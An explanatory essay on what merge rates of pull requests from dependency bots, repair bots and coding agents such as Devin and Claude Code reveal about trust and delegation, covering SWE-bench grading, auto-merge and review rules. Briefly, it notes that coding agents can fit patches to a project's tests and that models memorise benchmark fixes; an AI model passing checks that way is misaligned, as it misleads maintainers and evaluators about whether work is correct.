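# What acceptance rates of bot-authored pull requests reveal about trust in autonomous agents

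## Pull requests, acceptance rates and degrees of delegation

A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a software project's code. The proposer opens it on a hosting site, most often GitHub, where other people can read the altered lines and comment on them. The project's maintainers, the people with the right to merge changes, decide whether it goes in. Programs have opened PRs for years. Automation bots such as Dependabot and Renovate follow fixed rules and mostly propose newer versions of the libraries a project uses. Coding agents, which spread in 2025, use a language model to plan, write and submit a change with little or no human typing. Examples are GitHub Copilot's coding agent, OpenAI Codex, Devin and Claude Code.

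Every decision on a PR in a public project leaves a public record. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a version of AIDev, a dataset of agent PRs from GitHub, that contained 2.7 million PRs. A high share of merged PRs may be a sign that people trust the agent, depending on who decided to merge them and what the agent could have done without that decision.

### The path of one PR

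Qi and colleagues describe one agent PR in detail. A function in the scheduling program Cal.com needed about six seconds to process hundreds of date ranges. At 01:51 Devin opened a PR that replaced a nested loop with a faster lookup, added a performance test and reported a new time of about 70 milliseconds. Three minutes later a maintainer proposed tightening the test's limit from two seconds to one. At 03:00 a second maintainer approved the change and the first one merged it. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. The person who asked Devin for the work is named in the PR description and is apparently the maintainer who merged it.

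Before merging a pull request, most projects also run continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each proposed change. CI can show that a change breaks something, but people decide whether the project wants the change.

Each step has its own access rule. Anyone can open a PR in a public project by copying the repository (the code with its history), editing the copy and proposing the edits. Asking a particular person for a review requires write access, according to GitHub. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, if a project requires reviews from people with write or admin permissions, only their approvals count, and authors cannot approve their own PRs. Under the same rules, a person who assigns an issue to Copilot cannot approve the resulting PR, and Copilot's own reviews do not count toward the requirement. The rule names only Copilot.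 If another agent posts from its own bot account, its operator (the person who runs it) is formally a different user from the author, so an approval that looks independent may come from whoever ordered the work.

Merging requires write access, and owners and administrators can merge without approval even when a repository requires review. A PR can also end without a merge if a maintainer closes it, the author withdraws it, or a bot closes it after a long period of inactivity. If nobody acts, it stays open.

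### What an acceptance rate counts

The acceptance rate, also called the merge rate, is properly the number of merged PRs divided by the number of decided ones. Suppose agents open 100 PRs in a project, and by the day of counting maintainers have merged 60 and closed 25 unmerged, while 15 are still open. The acceptance rate is then 60 out of 85, or 71%. Dividing by all 100 PRs would give 60%, but this counts every open PR as a failure, even one that arrived the day before. Excluding open PRs, however, inflates the rate where maintainers leave PRs they dislike open instead of closing them.

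Published figures use both denominators. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, followed 33,596 agent PRs from the more popular repositories in AIDev and found 71.5% merged, 21.6% closed unmerged and 6.9% open. About 77% of the decided PRs were therefore merged. The open share was notably higher for Copilot than for other agents, so the choice of denominator also affects comparisons between agents. The "merged" label also misses some merged PRs. An older study, *The promises and perils of mining GitHub*, found that almost 40% of all PRs did not appear as merged even though they were. For example, a maintainer may copy the changes in by hand and then close the PR.

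Agent pull requests often close for reasons other than rejection. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 agent PRs that had closed without being merged. In 35.7% they saw a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer saying the change did not work. Another 31.2% had closed for workflow reasons, and the remaining 33.1% showed no reason.

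Agent PRs can go unmerged for ordinary workflow reasons. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that 23% of 600 unmerged agent PRs were duplicates, including one that a maintainer closed as "Superseded by PR #715". *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that project automation had closed 9.2% of the unmerged bug fixes after a period without activity. Other PRs were exploratory from the start. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 5 of 92 closed Claude Code PRs had served only to trigger the automatic checks.

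If the invented project's 25 closed PRs follow the shares from Peralta and colleagues, excluding the workflow closures raises the acceptance rate from 71% to 78%. Counting only clear failures as rejections raises it to 87%. That last figure is probably too high, since a maintainer who closes a PR without comment may well have read it and disliked it. The correction also varies by agent, because clear failures made up 47.8% of the closed Codex PRs in the sample and 24.2% of Devin's.

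The author's standing matters too, and did before coding agents existed. Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb (2014), in *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub*, analysed 659,501 closed PRs from 12,482 projects, 72.3% of them merged. They used a regression to estimate how each feature was associated with the odds of a merge (the chance of a merge divided by the chance of closure without one), holding the other features constant. The odds were 2.87 times as high when the submitter followed the person handling the PR on GitHub, 1.64 times as high when the submitter was a collaborator on the project, and only 1.17 times as high when the PR included tests. As a rough guide, starting from 72.3%, a factor of 2.87 raises the chance of a merge to about 88%, and a factor of 1.17 raises it to about 75%. These are associations, and people who follow a maintainer may know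 better what the project wants.

An agent may therefore benefit from its operator's standing. Watanabe and colleagues controlled for this by comparing 567 Claude Code PRs with 567 PRs that the same people had submitted to the same repositories without the agent. The acceptance rate was 83.8% for the Claude Code PRs and 91.0% for the others. Both rates are well above the average that Tsay and colleagues found, so comparing the agent with that average would have put it ahead of humans.

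### A ladder of delegation

Delegation means giving an agent the right to take a step without a person deciding on that step. For changes to code, the possible arrangements form a ladder:

1. The agent suggests code, and a person decides what to put into a change of their own.
2. The agent opens a PR. It can now take up the maintainers' time, but it has no way into the code.
3. The agent's PR goes in after third-party approval, meaning approval by someone other than the PR's author or the agent's operator.
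4. The operator merges the agent's PR with nobody else's approval. This is a self-merge.
5. Software merges the PR once set conditions hold, for instance that all tests pass. Under this arrangement, called auto-merge, no person decides on the single PR. Some projects treat their dependency bots this way.

An acceptance rate may cover PRs from one of these levels of delegation or from several, and readers can't tell which from the rate alone. For example, three projects could each merge 90 of 100 agent PRs. In the first, independent reviewers approve the 90. In the second, a developer runs the agent and merges the PRs she likes, perhaps after discarding several bad attempts that never became PRs. In the third, a rule merges every PR that passes CI, so the 90% is just the CI pass rate. Only the first project's rate reflects a second person's judgement, but the third project has delegated the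 most authority. Suggestions at the lowest level aren't counted because they become part of a human's PR.

Self-merges are common enough to dominate an acceptance rate that includes them. In *Pull Request Decision Explained*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) studied 3,347,937 closed PRs, all predating coding agents, and found that submitters had merged or closed 43.6% of them themselves. Whether the submitter and decider were the same person explained the outcome better than any other factor in the model.

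The information on agents is patchier. Nachuma and Zibran point out that AIDev does not separate PRs that an agent submitted autonomously from those where a person invoked the agent. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agent PRs have no record of human review. That is an upper limit on the share that went unread, since an operator can read a change on their own screen before the PR exists and leave no trace on GitHub.

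### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Companies that build agents usually advertise a benchmark pass rate, the share of a fixed set of tasks on which the agent's patch (its set of edits) passes automated tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known benchmark of this kind, *SWE-bench*, from PRs. They collected about 90,000 PRs from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then dropped every PR whose fix did not make at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

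On SWE-bench, the agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix, but does not see the tests. The grader then applies the agent's patch and runs the tests that failed before the human fix and should now pass, along with those that passed before and should still pass. The agent gets no credit if any test fails, and no person reads the code. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks vetted by engineers, the top score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

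Hidden tests sometimes reject correct fixes and sometimes accept incorrect ones. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that one of its models did not reliably solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Incorrect fixes can pass because the grader runs only the test files that the original PR modified. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes a patch to the web framework Django that passes those files but fails another of the project's tests.

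Memorization is a further problem, since every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. The company stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which pass rates rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

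Even with better tests, benchmark tasks would differ from ordinary PRs. Each task comes from a change that maintainers wanted and merged, so the duplicates and unwanted features that account for many closures on GitHub cannot occur. The tasks are also small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of them in under an hour. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has separately asked maintainers whether they would merge the patches that pass.

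### From a passing patch to delegated work

Several things have to go right between a good score and an agent that people can leave alone. Let A stand for "a maintainer assigns the task to the agent", T for "the tests pass", R for "a reviewer approves", N for "no human has to rework the patch" and H for "the change holds after merging", with no later revert or repair. The probability that all five happen is

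P(A, T, R, N, H) = P(A) × P(T | A) × P(R | A, T) × P(N | A, T, R) × P(H | A, T, R, N)

where the upright bar means "given that".

In a hypothetical project with invented rates, maintainers assign an agent 500 of 1,000 tasks. The tests pass on 80% of these, or 400, and reviewers approve 75% of the 400, or 300. Of those, 80% need no human rework, which leaves 240, and 90% of the 240 hold up, which leaves 216. So an agent with an 80% pass rate completes about 22% of the project's work unaided, or 43% of what it was given. Its acceptance rate is 75% if it opens a PR only after the tests pass, and 60% if it opens one for every task. Raising the pass rate to 90%, with the other rates unchanged, increases the number of tasks completed unaided only from 216 to 243.

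These probabilities are conditional, so a pass rate from SWE-bench, an acceptance rate from GitHub and a rework rate from another source cannot be multiplied together, because each describes a different population of tasks. For example, maintainers probably hand over the easier tasks first, which raises P(T | A).

Studies also differ in what they count as revision. Watanabe and colleagues found that 54.9% of merged Claude Code PRs were merged with only their original commit, while the other 45.1% were revised. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers were involved in only 15.4% of 364 merged agent PRs. In half of these, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half a reviewer added commits. Much of the gap between 45.1% and 15.4% probably comes from what each team counted, since an operator who quietly corrects the agent's work adds a commit but leaves no sign of a reviewer.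 Revision is also normal for people, whose matched PRs were merged unrevised 58.5% of the time.

Even a reliable estimate of the whole product would not settle how much authority to give an agent, because undoing a mistake can take much longer than reviewing a change. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and catches every bad change, while a bad change that slips through takes 16 hours to find and undo. Skipping the review then saves time only if fewer than one change in 48, or about 2%, is bad. If an agent is right nine times out of ten, maintainers could sensibly merge 90% of its PRs and still insist on reviewing every one.

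## Bots that update dependencies

Most software relies on libraries that other people write and update. A project lists these dependencies in a manifest, a file that states which versions it accepts (`package.json` in JavaScript projects). Somebody has to notice each new release, change the version number and check that the project still works. Many developers put this off, even though old versions may contain known security flaws. Update bots detect new releases and open PRs that change the version number. Dependabot alone opened more than 75 million PRs in 2022, according to *Reducing Alert Fatigue via AI-Assisted Negotiation* (2025).

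### From a new release to a pull request

Many libraries use semantic versioning to number their releases. In version 2.3.1, the 2 is the major version, which increases when a release may break programs that use the library. The 3 is the minor version, for new features that shouldn't break existing programs, and the 1 is the patch version, for bug fixes. A manifest can name one exact version or a range. In npm, the package system for JavaScript, `^1.0.0` accepts any later version below 2.0.0.

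Dependabot started in 2017. GitHub bought it in 2019 and later built it into the site. According to *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice*, by He, He and colleagues, a maintainer adds a configuration file that tells the bot to check for new versions daily, weekly or monthly. When the bot finds one, it writes the new version number into the manifest and opens a PR, and CI builds and tests the result. A maintainer then merges or closes the PR. If a newer version comes out before then, Dependabot closes its PR and opens another. It also closes the PR if someone has made the update by hand.

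Security updates start from a published vulnerability instead of a new release. Dependabot then proposes the lowest version without the flaw, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Dependabot’s Impact on Vulnerability Mitigation*. Renovate, another bot from 2017, follows the same basic steps but has more settings. It can combine related updates in one PR and merge PRs itself.

Greenkeeper, which shut down in 2020, worked only with npm. It first opened a PR for every new version, but its makers later redesigned it to open fewer (Neighbourhoodie, 2025). According to Greenkeeper's documentation, the later version opened a PR only when a release fell outside the version range in the project's manifest. For a release inside the range, it ran the project's tests in the background. If they failed, it opened an issue, which is an entry in the project's list of problems.

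### A third of all pull requests

GHTorrent, an archive of public activity on GitHub, contains 20,623,320 pull requests (PRs) from January 2019 to May 2020. Bots opened 6,853,040 of them, about a third. Of the bot PRs, 37.38% were merged, compared with 72.53% of the human ones. The first human comment or closure came after 12.3 hours on average for a bot PR and after 13 minutes for a human one.

GitHub adds the suffix `[bot]` to some bot accounts, and people cannot use square brackets in usernames. Only 1,295 accounts had the suffix. A search for names that end in "bot" or follow similar patterns raised the total to 4,409, probably including a few people. Manual checks of very active accounts added 96, and a list from earlier research added 149. The archive has an unexplained gap from early July 2019 to early January 2020, so about six of the 17 months are largely missing.

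Both merge rates count every PR in the archive, including those still open. This probably lowers the bots' rate more, because their PRs wait longer. If a quarter of the bot PRs were still open, the acceptance rate among decided ones would be about 50%. The difference in average response time is only 0.06 standard deviations, so response times vary far more within each group than between the two. An average of 13 minutes suggests that many people closed or merged their own PRs almost at once, which would fit the finding by Zhang and colleagues that submitters handled 43.6% of PRs themselves.

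Bot and human PRs contain different work, which is the biggest difficulty in comparing them. Eight dependency bots (counting Dependabot's two accounts separately) opened about 76% of all the bot PRs, so the comparison is largely between version updates and everything that people do on GitHub. A version update becomes obsolete as soon as the next version appears, which rarely happens to a new feature or a bug fix.

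### Why so many updates go unmerged

In *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests*, Alfadel, Costa and colleagues looked at why Dependabot's security pull requests (PRs) close. They collected PRs from 2,904 JavaScript projects between June 2017 and April 2020. Of the 13,003 that were no longer open, maintainers or their tools had merged 65.42%, after a median of one day. The other 34.58% closed without a merge, after a median of eight days.

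Most of the security PRs that were closed without merging, a third of the total, were no longer needed. According to the discussions on the closed PRs, 50.8% had been replaced by a newer PR, and in another 30.1% the project had already made the update by hand. A further 6.6% concerned a dependency that the project had since removed, and 6.4% a dependency that could not be updated because another one required the old version. Failing tests accounted for only 3.2%, and project rules, such as a licence agreement that a bot cannot sign, for 1.1%.

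If these shares hold for all 4,497 unmerged PRs, maintainers turned down about 190 because of tests or project rules, which is 1.5% of all decided PRs. Counting the manual updates as accepted would raise the acceptance rate from 65% to about 76%. The 1.5% surely understates maintainers' reluctance, though, because a PR replaced by a newer one sat unmerged until the newer one arrived, and some maintainers may have ignored it on purpose.

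He et al. found a similar pattern in ordinary updates. In 1,823 projects, 70.13% of 502,752 regular Dependabot PRs were merged, half of them within about four hours. This sample favours the bot because the researchers chose only projects that had already merged at least ten Dependabot PRs, which excluded projects that installed Dependabot and ignored it. The researchers also examined ten closed PRs that people had interacted with and found that Dependabot itself had closed nine.

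In a survey of 131 developers by the same team, some said they merge the bot's PRs quickly if the tests pass and otherwise do the update themselves. Others said they never merge the PRs, so the bot's acceptance rate among them is zero even when they find it useful. One of them wrote, "I just use it for notifications about updates".

Updates also happen without a PR. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) traced 1,677 cases in which a Java project adopted a security fix from a library, and 41.7% had no linked PR or issue. In a sample of 171 linked cases, bots had opened the PR or issue in 69. Projects adopted the fix after 9 days in those cases, compared with 89 days when developers had opened the PR or issue. Studies limited to bot PRs therefore miss many updates and mostly cover the fast ones.

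Whether projects stay more up to date with a bot is a better test of its usefulness than how many of its pull requests they merge. Mirhosseini and Parnin, in *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, compared 2,578 JavaScript projects that used Greenkeeper with 1,273 that used no such tool. Only about a third of Greenkeeper's pull requests were merged, yet the projects that received them upgraded 1.6 times as often as those with no tool. Another 3,619 projects, which displayed a badge showing whether their dependencies were current, upgraded 1.4 times as often. Developers who install a bot may care more about updates to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that the bot caused the whole difference.

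He et al. measured how far 613 npm projects lagged behind the newest releases before and after adopting Dependabot. The average lag fell from 74 to 49 days in the 90 days before adoption, and to 25 days in the 90 days after. They tried to separate the bot's effect from the earlier decline with a regression, which still found a drop of about 31 days at adoption. However, the projects chose when to adopt Dependabot, and some may have cleared a backlog at the same time.

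Two 2026 papers give more recent figures from scientific software projects. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* covers nf-core, a community that builds data-analysis pipelines, and *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* covers Galaxy, a platform for scientific analysis.

| Author of the PR | Merged in nf-core | Merged in Galaxy |
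|---|---:|---:|
| People | 96.93% | 88.74% |
| Renovate | 98.46% | no separate figure |
| Dependabot | 72.13% | 68.61% |
| Other bots | 51.94% | 63.72% |

nf-core projects accepted Renovate's pull requests slightly more often than people's, but their acceptance rate for Dependabot was 26 percentage points lower than for Renovate. Both bots mostly propose new version numbers, so how a project sets up its bot may matter more than whether the author is a machine. The two bots may also have worked on different repositories within nf-core, which could explain part of the gap.

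A bot can also get credit for a person's work when a PR is merged. Some updates break the project until someone adapts its source code. *Update from Hell* (2026) turned 203 merged bot PRs that needed such repairs into test tasks for coding agents. Each of these PRs counts toward the bot's acceptance rate, although changing the version number was easier than repairing the code.

### Noise

Bots can send more PRs than developers want to read, causing what Mirhosseini and Parnin call notification fatigue. Several developers told them that library authors could be "trigger happy", publishing a release, spotting a leftover line of debugging code and publishing again within minutes. Every project that uses the library then gets several PRs in a row. The researchers also describe "upgrade suspicion", in which one bad update makes a developer wary of all later ones.

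*Don't Disturb Me* (Wessel, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 21 people who maintained projects, contributed to them or built bots. The central complaint, which 12 of them raised, was noise: long messages, too many actions and work nobody had requested. Noise also makes important messages harder to find. The interviews covered many kinds of bots, so they are better evidence of why people ignore bots than of how often this happens.

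Greenkeeper's redesign shows how hard the problem is to fix, because it led to fewer pull requests but more issues. *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch* (Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues, 2023) analysed 93,196 of these issues and found that Greenkeeper had opened about half of all issues in the projects studied. About a fifth of users' comments on these issues described a false alarm, where the tests had failed for some reason other than the new version.

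Greenkeeper also tried to repair each failure by returning to the previous version of the library. The tests still failed in more than two thirds of these attempts, even though going back should nearly always work because it restores the code the project was already using. When the researchers looked closer, they often found an unrelated cause, such as a badly configured test system. The bot could detect that a test had failed but not why, so it sent people to investigate harmless updates.

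Dependabot's users have tried to reduce the number of PRs it opens. In the projects that He and colleagues studied, 56.2% of settings called for daily checks, but developers in 336 projects later made the checks less frequent. Dependabot also limits how many of its PRs can be open at once, with a default of five. Of the changes to this limit made more than 90 days after adoption, 62.5% lowered it. Some maintainers told the bot to skip certain libraries. GitHub has since made Dependabot stop opening PRs in inactive repositories.

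The acceptance rate also depends on how often a bot checks for new versions and whether it groups updates. With less frequent checks, maintainers have more time to merge a PR before a newer version replaces it, so the rate may rise even if they don't trust the bot more. Grouping has a less predictable effect. If a bot puts ten updates into one PR and one of them breaks the tests, the maintainer may reject all ten, but ten accepted updates count as only one merge.

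He and colleagues confirmed that 206 of their 1,823 projects had dropped Dependabot, but only 27 gave reasons. Nine of the 27 complained of too many notifications, seven cited the lack of grouped updates and three the lack of auto-merge. Most of the 206 projects (141) switched to other automation, most often Renovate. *Dependency management bots in open-source systems* (Erlenhov et al., 2022) found that 77% of a separate sample of 93 projects had tried more than one bot.

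### Letting the updates merge themselves

Auto-merge reduces the noise by merging PRs without waiting for a person to respond. The early version of Dependabot offered it as an option for projects with CI. In Alfadel and colleagues' model, the odds that a PR would be merged within four days were about 3.7 times as high with auto-merge on. Neither the severity of the security flaw nor the size of the version change made a clear difference.

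GitHub left auto-merge out of the version of Dependabot that it built into its site, arguing that the feature could spread malicious code without any maintainer seeing it. In the survey by He and colleagues, 19 developers still listed auto-merge among the features they wanted, and one said that it "basically already happens when I merge such PRs". Some projects built their own auto-merge with CI scripts or outside tools, which merged 8.17% of the PRs in the study, or about one in nine of those that were merged. Some of these setups broke when GitHub restricted what scripts could do on Dependabot's PRs, and several projects then left Dependabot.

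Developers usually decide whether a bot may merge an update without review based on the kind of update. In *Painless Dependency Upgrades with Renovate App*, the programmer Bahmutov lets Renovate merge updates that pass his tests, except for major versions, which he reviews himself. He stresses that this depends on good tests. Six developers surveyed by He et al. likewise said that Dependabot works well only in projects with a strong test suite.

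Dependabot also provides a compatibility score, the percentage of test runs that passed when other projects made the same update. Maintainers seem to take it seriously, since they merged only 30.2% of PRs with a score below 80%, against 80.3% of those with a perfect score. But few pairs of old and new versions have enough test results to produce a score. It was available for just 3.4% of PRs, so maintainers usually have only their own project's tests to go by.

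Newer data suggest that auto-merge is still a minority practice. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot. By then GitHub let people turn on auto-merge for individual PRs, and about 14% of the repositories used this feature on at least one Dependabot PR between July 2025 and April 2026. The true share that auto-merges is higher, since the figure leaves out projects that use their own scripts or other tools.

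In *Autonomy Is An Acquired Taste*, Ghorbani, Cassee and colleagues surveyed developers using pairs of invented pull request discussions in which one bot acted more independently than the other. Most preferred the less independent bot, but experienced developers were more willing to let bots act alone. The developers were reacting to short scenarios, so their answers may not match what they would allow in their own projects.

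### When a bad update gets through

A bot that merges whenever tests pass will let in any faults the tests miss. One developer in the study by Mirhosseini and Parnin upgraded a library for sending email, and the new version had dropped its built-in settings for services such as Gmail. Few projects test a feature like that thoroughly. The study also recorded 22,063 downgrades in Greenkeeper projects, against 136,459 upgrades, and on average a downgrade came two or three days after the upgrade. Some downgrades only narrowed the range of accepted versions and didn't reverse a bad update, but the figures still suggest that quite a few updates had problems that weren't apparent when they were merged.

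A malicious release is more dangerous, because its author can make sure all the tests pass. On March 31, 2026, attackers used a stolen npm account to publish versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library, that installed a program to control the victim's computer remotely. Tanaka and colleagues do not link any infections to auto-merge, but a bot that merges new releases within minutes would accept such a version before anyone had time to report it.

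Since July 2025, GitHub has let projects set a cooldown, which makes Dependabot wait some days before proposing a new release. By the end of April 2026, only 135 of the 1,462 repositories had set one, most often for seven days. GitHub later made three days the default for ordinary updates. Security updates still go out at once, since waiting would leave a known flaw open. The cooldown gives other people time to find problems in a release, and it works even if the maintainer never reads the PR.

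Coding agents also choose library versions, usually while doing another task. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found new dependencies in only 1.3% of 26,760 agent PRs. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found that when agents added or updated a dependency, they picked a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, more often than people did. Dependabot's security updates avoid the specific flaw that triggered them, because the bot looks up which versions have it.

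*YUL* (2026) describes a tool that checks the official package listing and blocks an agent from declaring an outdated version. With the tool, agents ended up using the newest release in 91 of 96 runs that had started with an old one. But a cooldown holds back the newest release, so a project that used both would have to decide which rule takes priority.

### More authority with a lower acceptance rate

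Suppose a project lets Renovate merge any minor update that passes the tests. Out of 100 PRs, 60 are merged this way, and the other 40 fail the tests or are replaced by PRs for newer versions. The same project uses a coding agent, and maintainers review its PRs and merge 84 out of 100, about the rate that Watanabe and colleagues found for Claude Code. The agent has the higher acceptance rate, but only the bot can change the project without a person's approval, which it does 60 times.

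Bahmutov publishes his own libraries, and his release system can also issue a new version of a library whenever Renovate updates a dependency that the library needs to run. Another developer's release can then reach his users through his project without a human decision in between.

Maintainers can let an update bot's pull requests merge automatically because the bot's task is narrow. It changes version numbers, and a maintainer can usually undo a faulty update by restoring the old version, though that will not undo damage from malicious code that has already run. A coding agent can change any part of a program, so a general permission to merge its work is much harder to define. But even a one-line update can bring in thousands of lines of new code that nobody in the project has read. A maintainer who switches on auto-merge is therefore trusting the library's authors and the project's own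 tests at least as much as the bot.

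## Bots that repair and refactor code

Update bots don't change a project's own code. Repairing that code is harder because a program needs a way to check whether its fix is right. Before language models, programs usually did this by running the project's tests. Researchers had built repair programs this way for about a decade, but had tried them only on bugs that people had already fixed.

### Repairnator

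Repairnator, a research bot that ran in 2017 and 2018, monitored Travis CI, a service that built and tested code for many GitHub projects, to find Java projects whose tests had just failed. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) describes how the bot read the log of the failed build, rebuilt the project on its own machine to confirm the failure, and then ran several repair programs. One of them, Nopol, analyzes the code as it runs to find a condition for an `if` statement that makes the failing test pass. Another handles null pointer errors, which occur when a program tries to use an object that doesn't exist. If a patch passed the tests, a team member reviewed it and proposed it to the project as a PR.

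Repairnator's first long run, from February to December 2017, produced no usable patches. Monperrus, Urli and colleagues (2018) reported in *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* that the bot examined 11,523 builds with failing tests, reproduced the failure in 3,551 of them and found 15 patches that made the tests pass. Some of these patches came after a developer had already fixed the bug, and others passed the tests only by coincidence.

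In the first half of 2018, Repairnator processed 6,173 failures. The team proposed 12 patches, and maintainers merged five. The first success came on January 12, when a build of the map software GeoWebCache failed at about 12:30 p.m. Repairnator detected the failure at 1:08 and produced a patch ten minutes later. A team member checked it, and the developer merged it at 2:10 with the comment "Weird, I thought I already fixed this". Another of the five patches, for Eclipse Ditto, added a condition before a call that sometimes crashed the program.

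Maintainers merged five of Repairnator's 12 pull requests, or 42%, a respectable rate for a new contributor. Those five are less than 0.1% of the 6,173 failures, which is a better measure of how much repair work the bot could take over. The acceptance rate leaves out every failure for which the bot had nothing to propose. It also leaves out patches that the team held back, and their number is unclear because the 2019 paper gives the number of drafted patches as 102 in one place and 12 in another. The other seven pull requests were not merged because the owner either never answered or asked for further changes, which Repairnator could not make.

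### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

An overfitting patch passes the tests without correctly fixing the bug. Suppose a program should call a function for every value up to 10, but the code checks `if (x < 10)`, which skips 10. The project's tests try 5, 10 and 20. The right repair is `x <= 10`. The condition `x != 20` also passes all three tests, although it is wrong for every value above 10 except 20. A repair program that accepts any condition consistent with the tests cannot distinguish between the two. The most common flaw in Repairnator's poor patches from 2017 was that they repaired only one faulty input.

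SWE-bench scores have the same weakness, as the faulty Django patch showed, although the benchmark hides its tests from the agent. Repairnator used the same tests to search for patches and then to evaluate them. A coding agent working in a real project can usually run the project's tests too, so it can also end up fitting its patch to them.

### SapFix and the engineer's last word

Facebook built a repair tool, SapFix, with stricter checks but still left the decision to people. The company's testing program, Sapienz, automatically operates its Android apps to find crashes, which SapFix then tries to repair. According to The Register (2018), SapFix may undo all or part of the change that introduced the crash, or apply a template derived from engineers' earlier fixes. If neither works, it tries small edits to the statement that crashed.

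Slides by Harman (2019), one of the engineers behind the tool, describe the rest of the process. SapFix builds the app with the patch, runs the engineers' tests, and runs Sapienz again to check that the crash is gone and no new one has appeared. If the patch passes, it goes to a developer, who can accept it, reject it or let it expire. According to the newsletter ByteByteGo, SapFix generated 165 patches for 57 crashes in a 90-day pilot, and the median time from detecting a fault to asking for approval was 69 minutes. With almost three patches per crash, the acceptance rate could not have been high even if SapFix had fixed every crash. If it had proposed all 165 patches and engineers had merged one for each crash, the rate would have been 35%.

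Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* states that engineers always confirm whether a fix should go out. A likely reason is that the checks mostly establish that the app no longer crashes. One crash in Harman's slides occurs at a line that reads the displayed user's name when there may be no user. A patch could skip that line whenever the user is missing. This would stop the crash, but if the app should always have a user at that point, the real bug would remain and be harder to notice. Similarly, undoing a change can stop a crash by removing the feature that caused it.

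Facebook tried to help engineers decide quickly whether to accept SapFix's patches. SapFix draws on a tool that learns from engineers' past fixes, and according to Facebook's paper *Getafix*, this makes the tool's suggestions easy to review.

### A human name for a bot

Monperrus and colleagues submitted Repairnator's PRs under the name of Luc Esape, an invented software engineer in their laboratory whose GitHub account had a profile picture. They did this because they expected maintainers to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. They later disclosed on each PR that Esape was a bot.

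The disguise kept any bias maintainers had against bots out of the test, but nobody could measure that bias because the team submitted no comparable patches under a bot's name. Even if the team had split the 12 PRs between two names, six under each would have been enough to reveal only a very large difference.

The name caused a problem when Luc Esape proposed the fix for Ditto. A developer replied that the project could accept code only from people who had signed the Eclipse Foundation's contributor agreement. A bot cannot sign one, and the team asks in its 2018 paper whether the patch belongs to the bot's operator, its programmer or the designer of the repair algorithm. The project did merge the fix, and a developer thanked Luc for "going through the Eclipse process".

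The team relied on evidence of bias from a different setting. In *Among the Machines*, Murgia, Janssens and colleagues (2016) built a bot that answered questions about error messages on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They first presented the bot as a human, then ran it again openly identified as a machine. *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* (Wyrich, Hebig and colleagues, 2020) reports that users responded significantly more negatively when the bot was identified as a machine.

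So a label can change how people receive the same work. But the two runs took place one after the other, so differences in the questions or readers may account for part of the gap. Wyrich and colleagues add that people on Stack Overflow expected to deal only with other people, whereas developers are used to bots in their projects. The experiment also can't explain the low merge rate of bots across GitHub, where most bot PRs were version updates.

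### A refactoring bot in a student team

Wyrich and colleagues tested Refactoring-Bot, which Wyrich and Bogner had built earlier, for 41 days in a team of 11 software engineering students who knew it was a bot. The bot refactors code, which means changing the code's structure without changing what the code does. It takes its tasks from a program that scans for "smells", patterns that work but suggest poor structure. It could make only a few kinds of changes, such as removing unused parameters or deleting commented-out code.

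The bot opened 14 PRs. The students merged ten, rejected none and left four open, so the acceptance rate was 100% of decided PRs and 71% of all PRs. In two of the open PRs, the bot had removed an unused parameter that the code should have used. This accidentally exposed a bug, and the students kept the PRs open as reminders.

At first the bot opened one PR a day. After 11 days the researchers interviewed the only two students who had dealt with it so far. They then restricted the bot to Tuesdays and Thursdays and to four open PRs at a time, as the students wished. Four PRs were already open when the second phase began on day 16, so the limit blocked the bot much of the time, and it opened only three more before the end.

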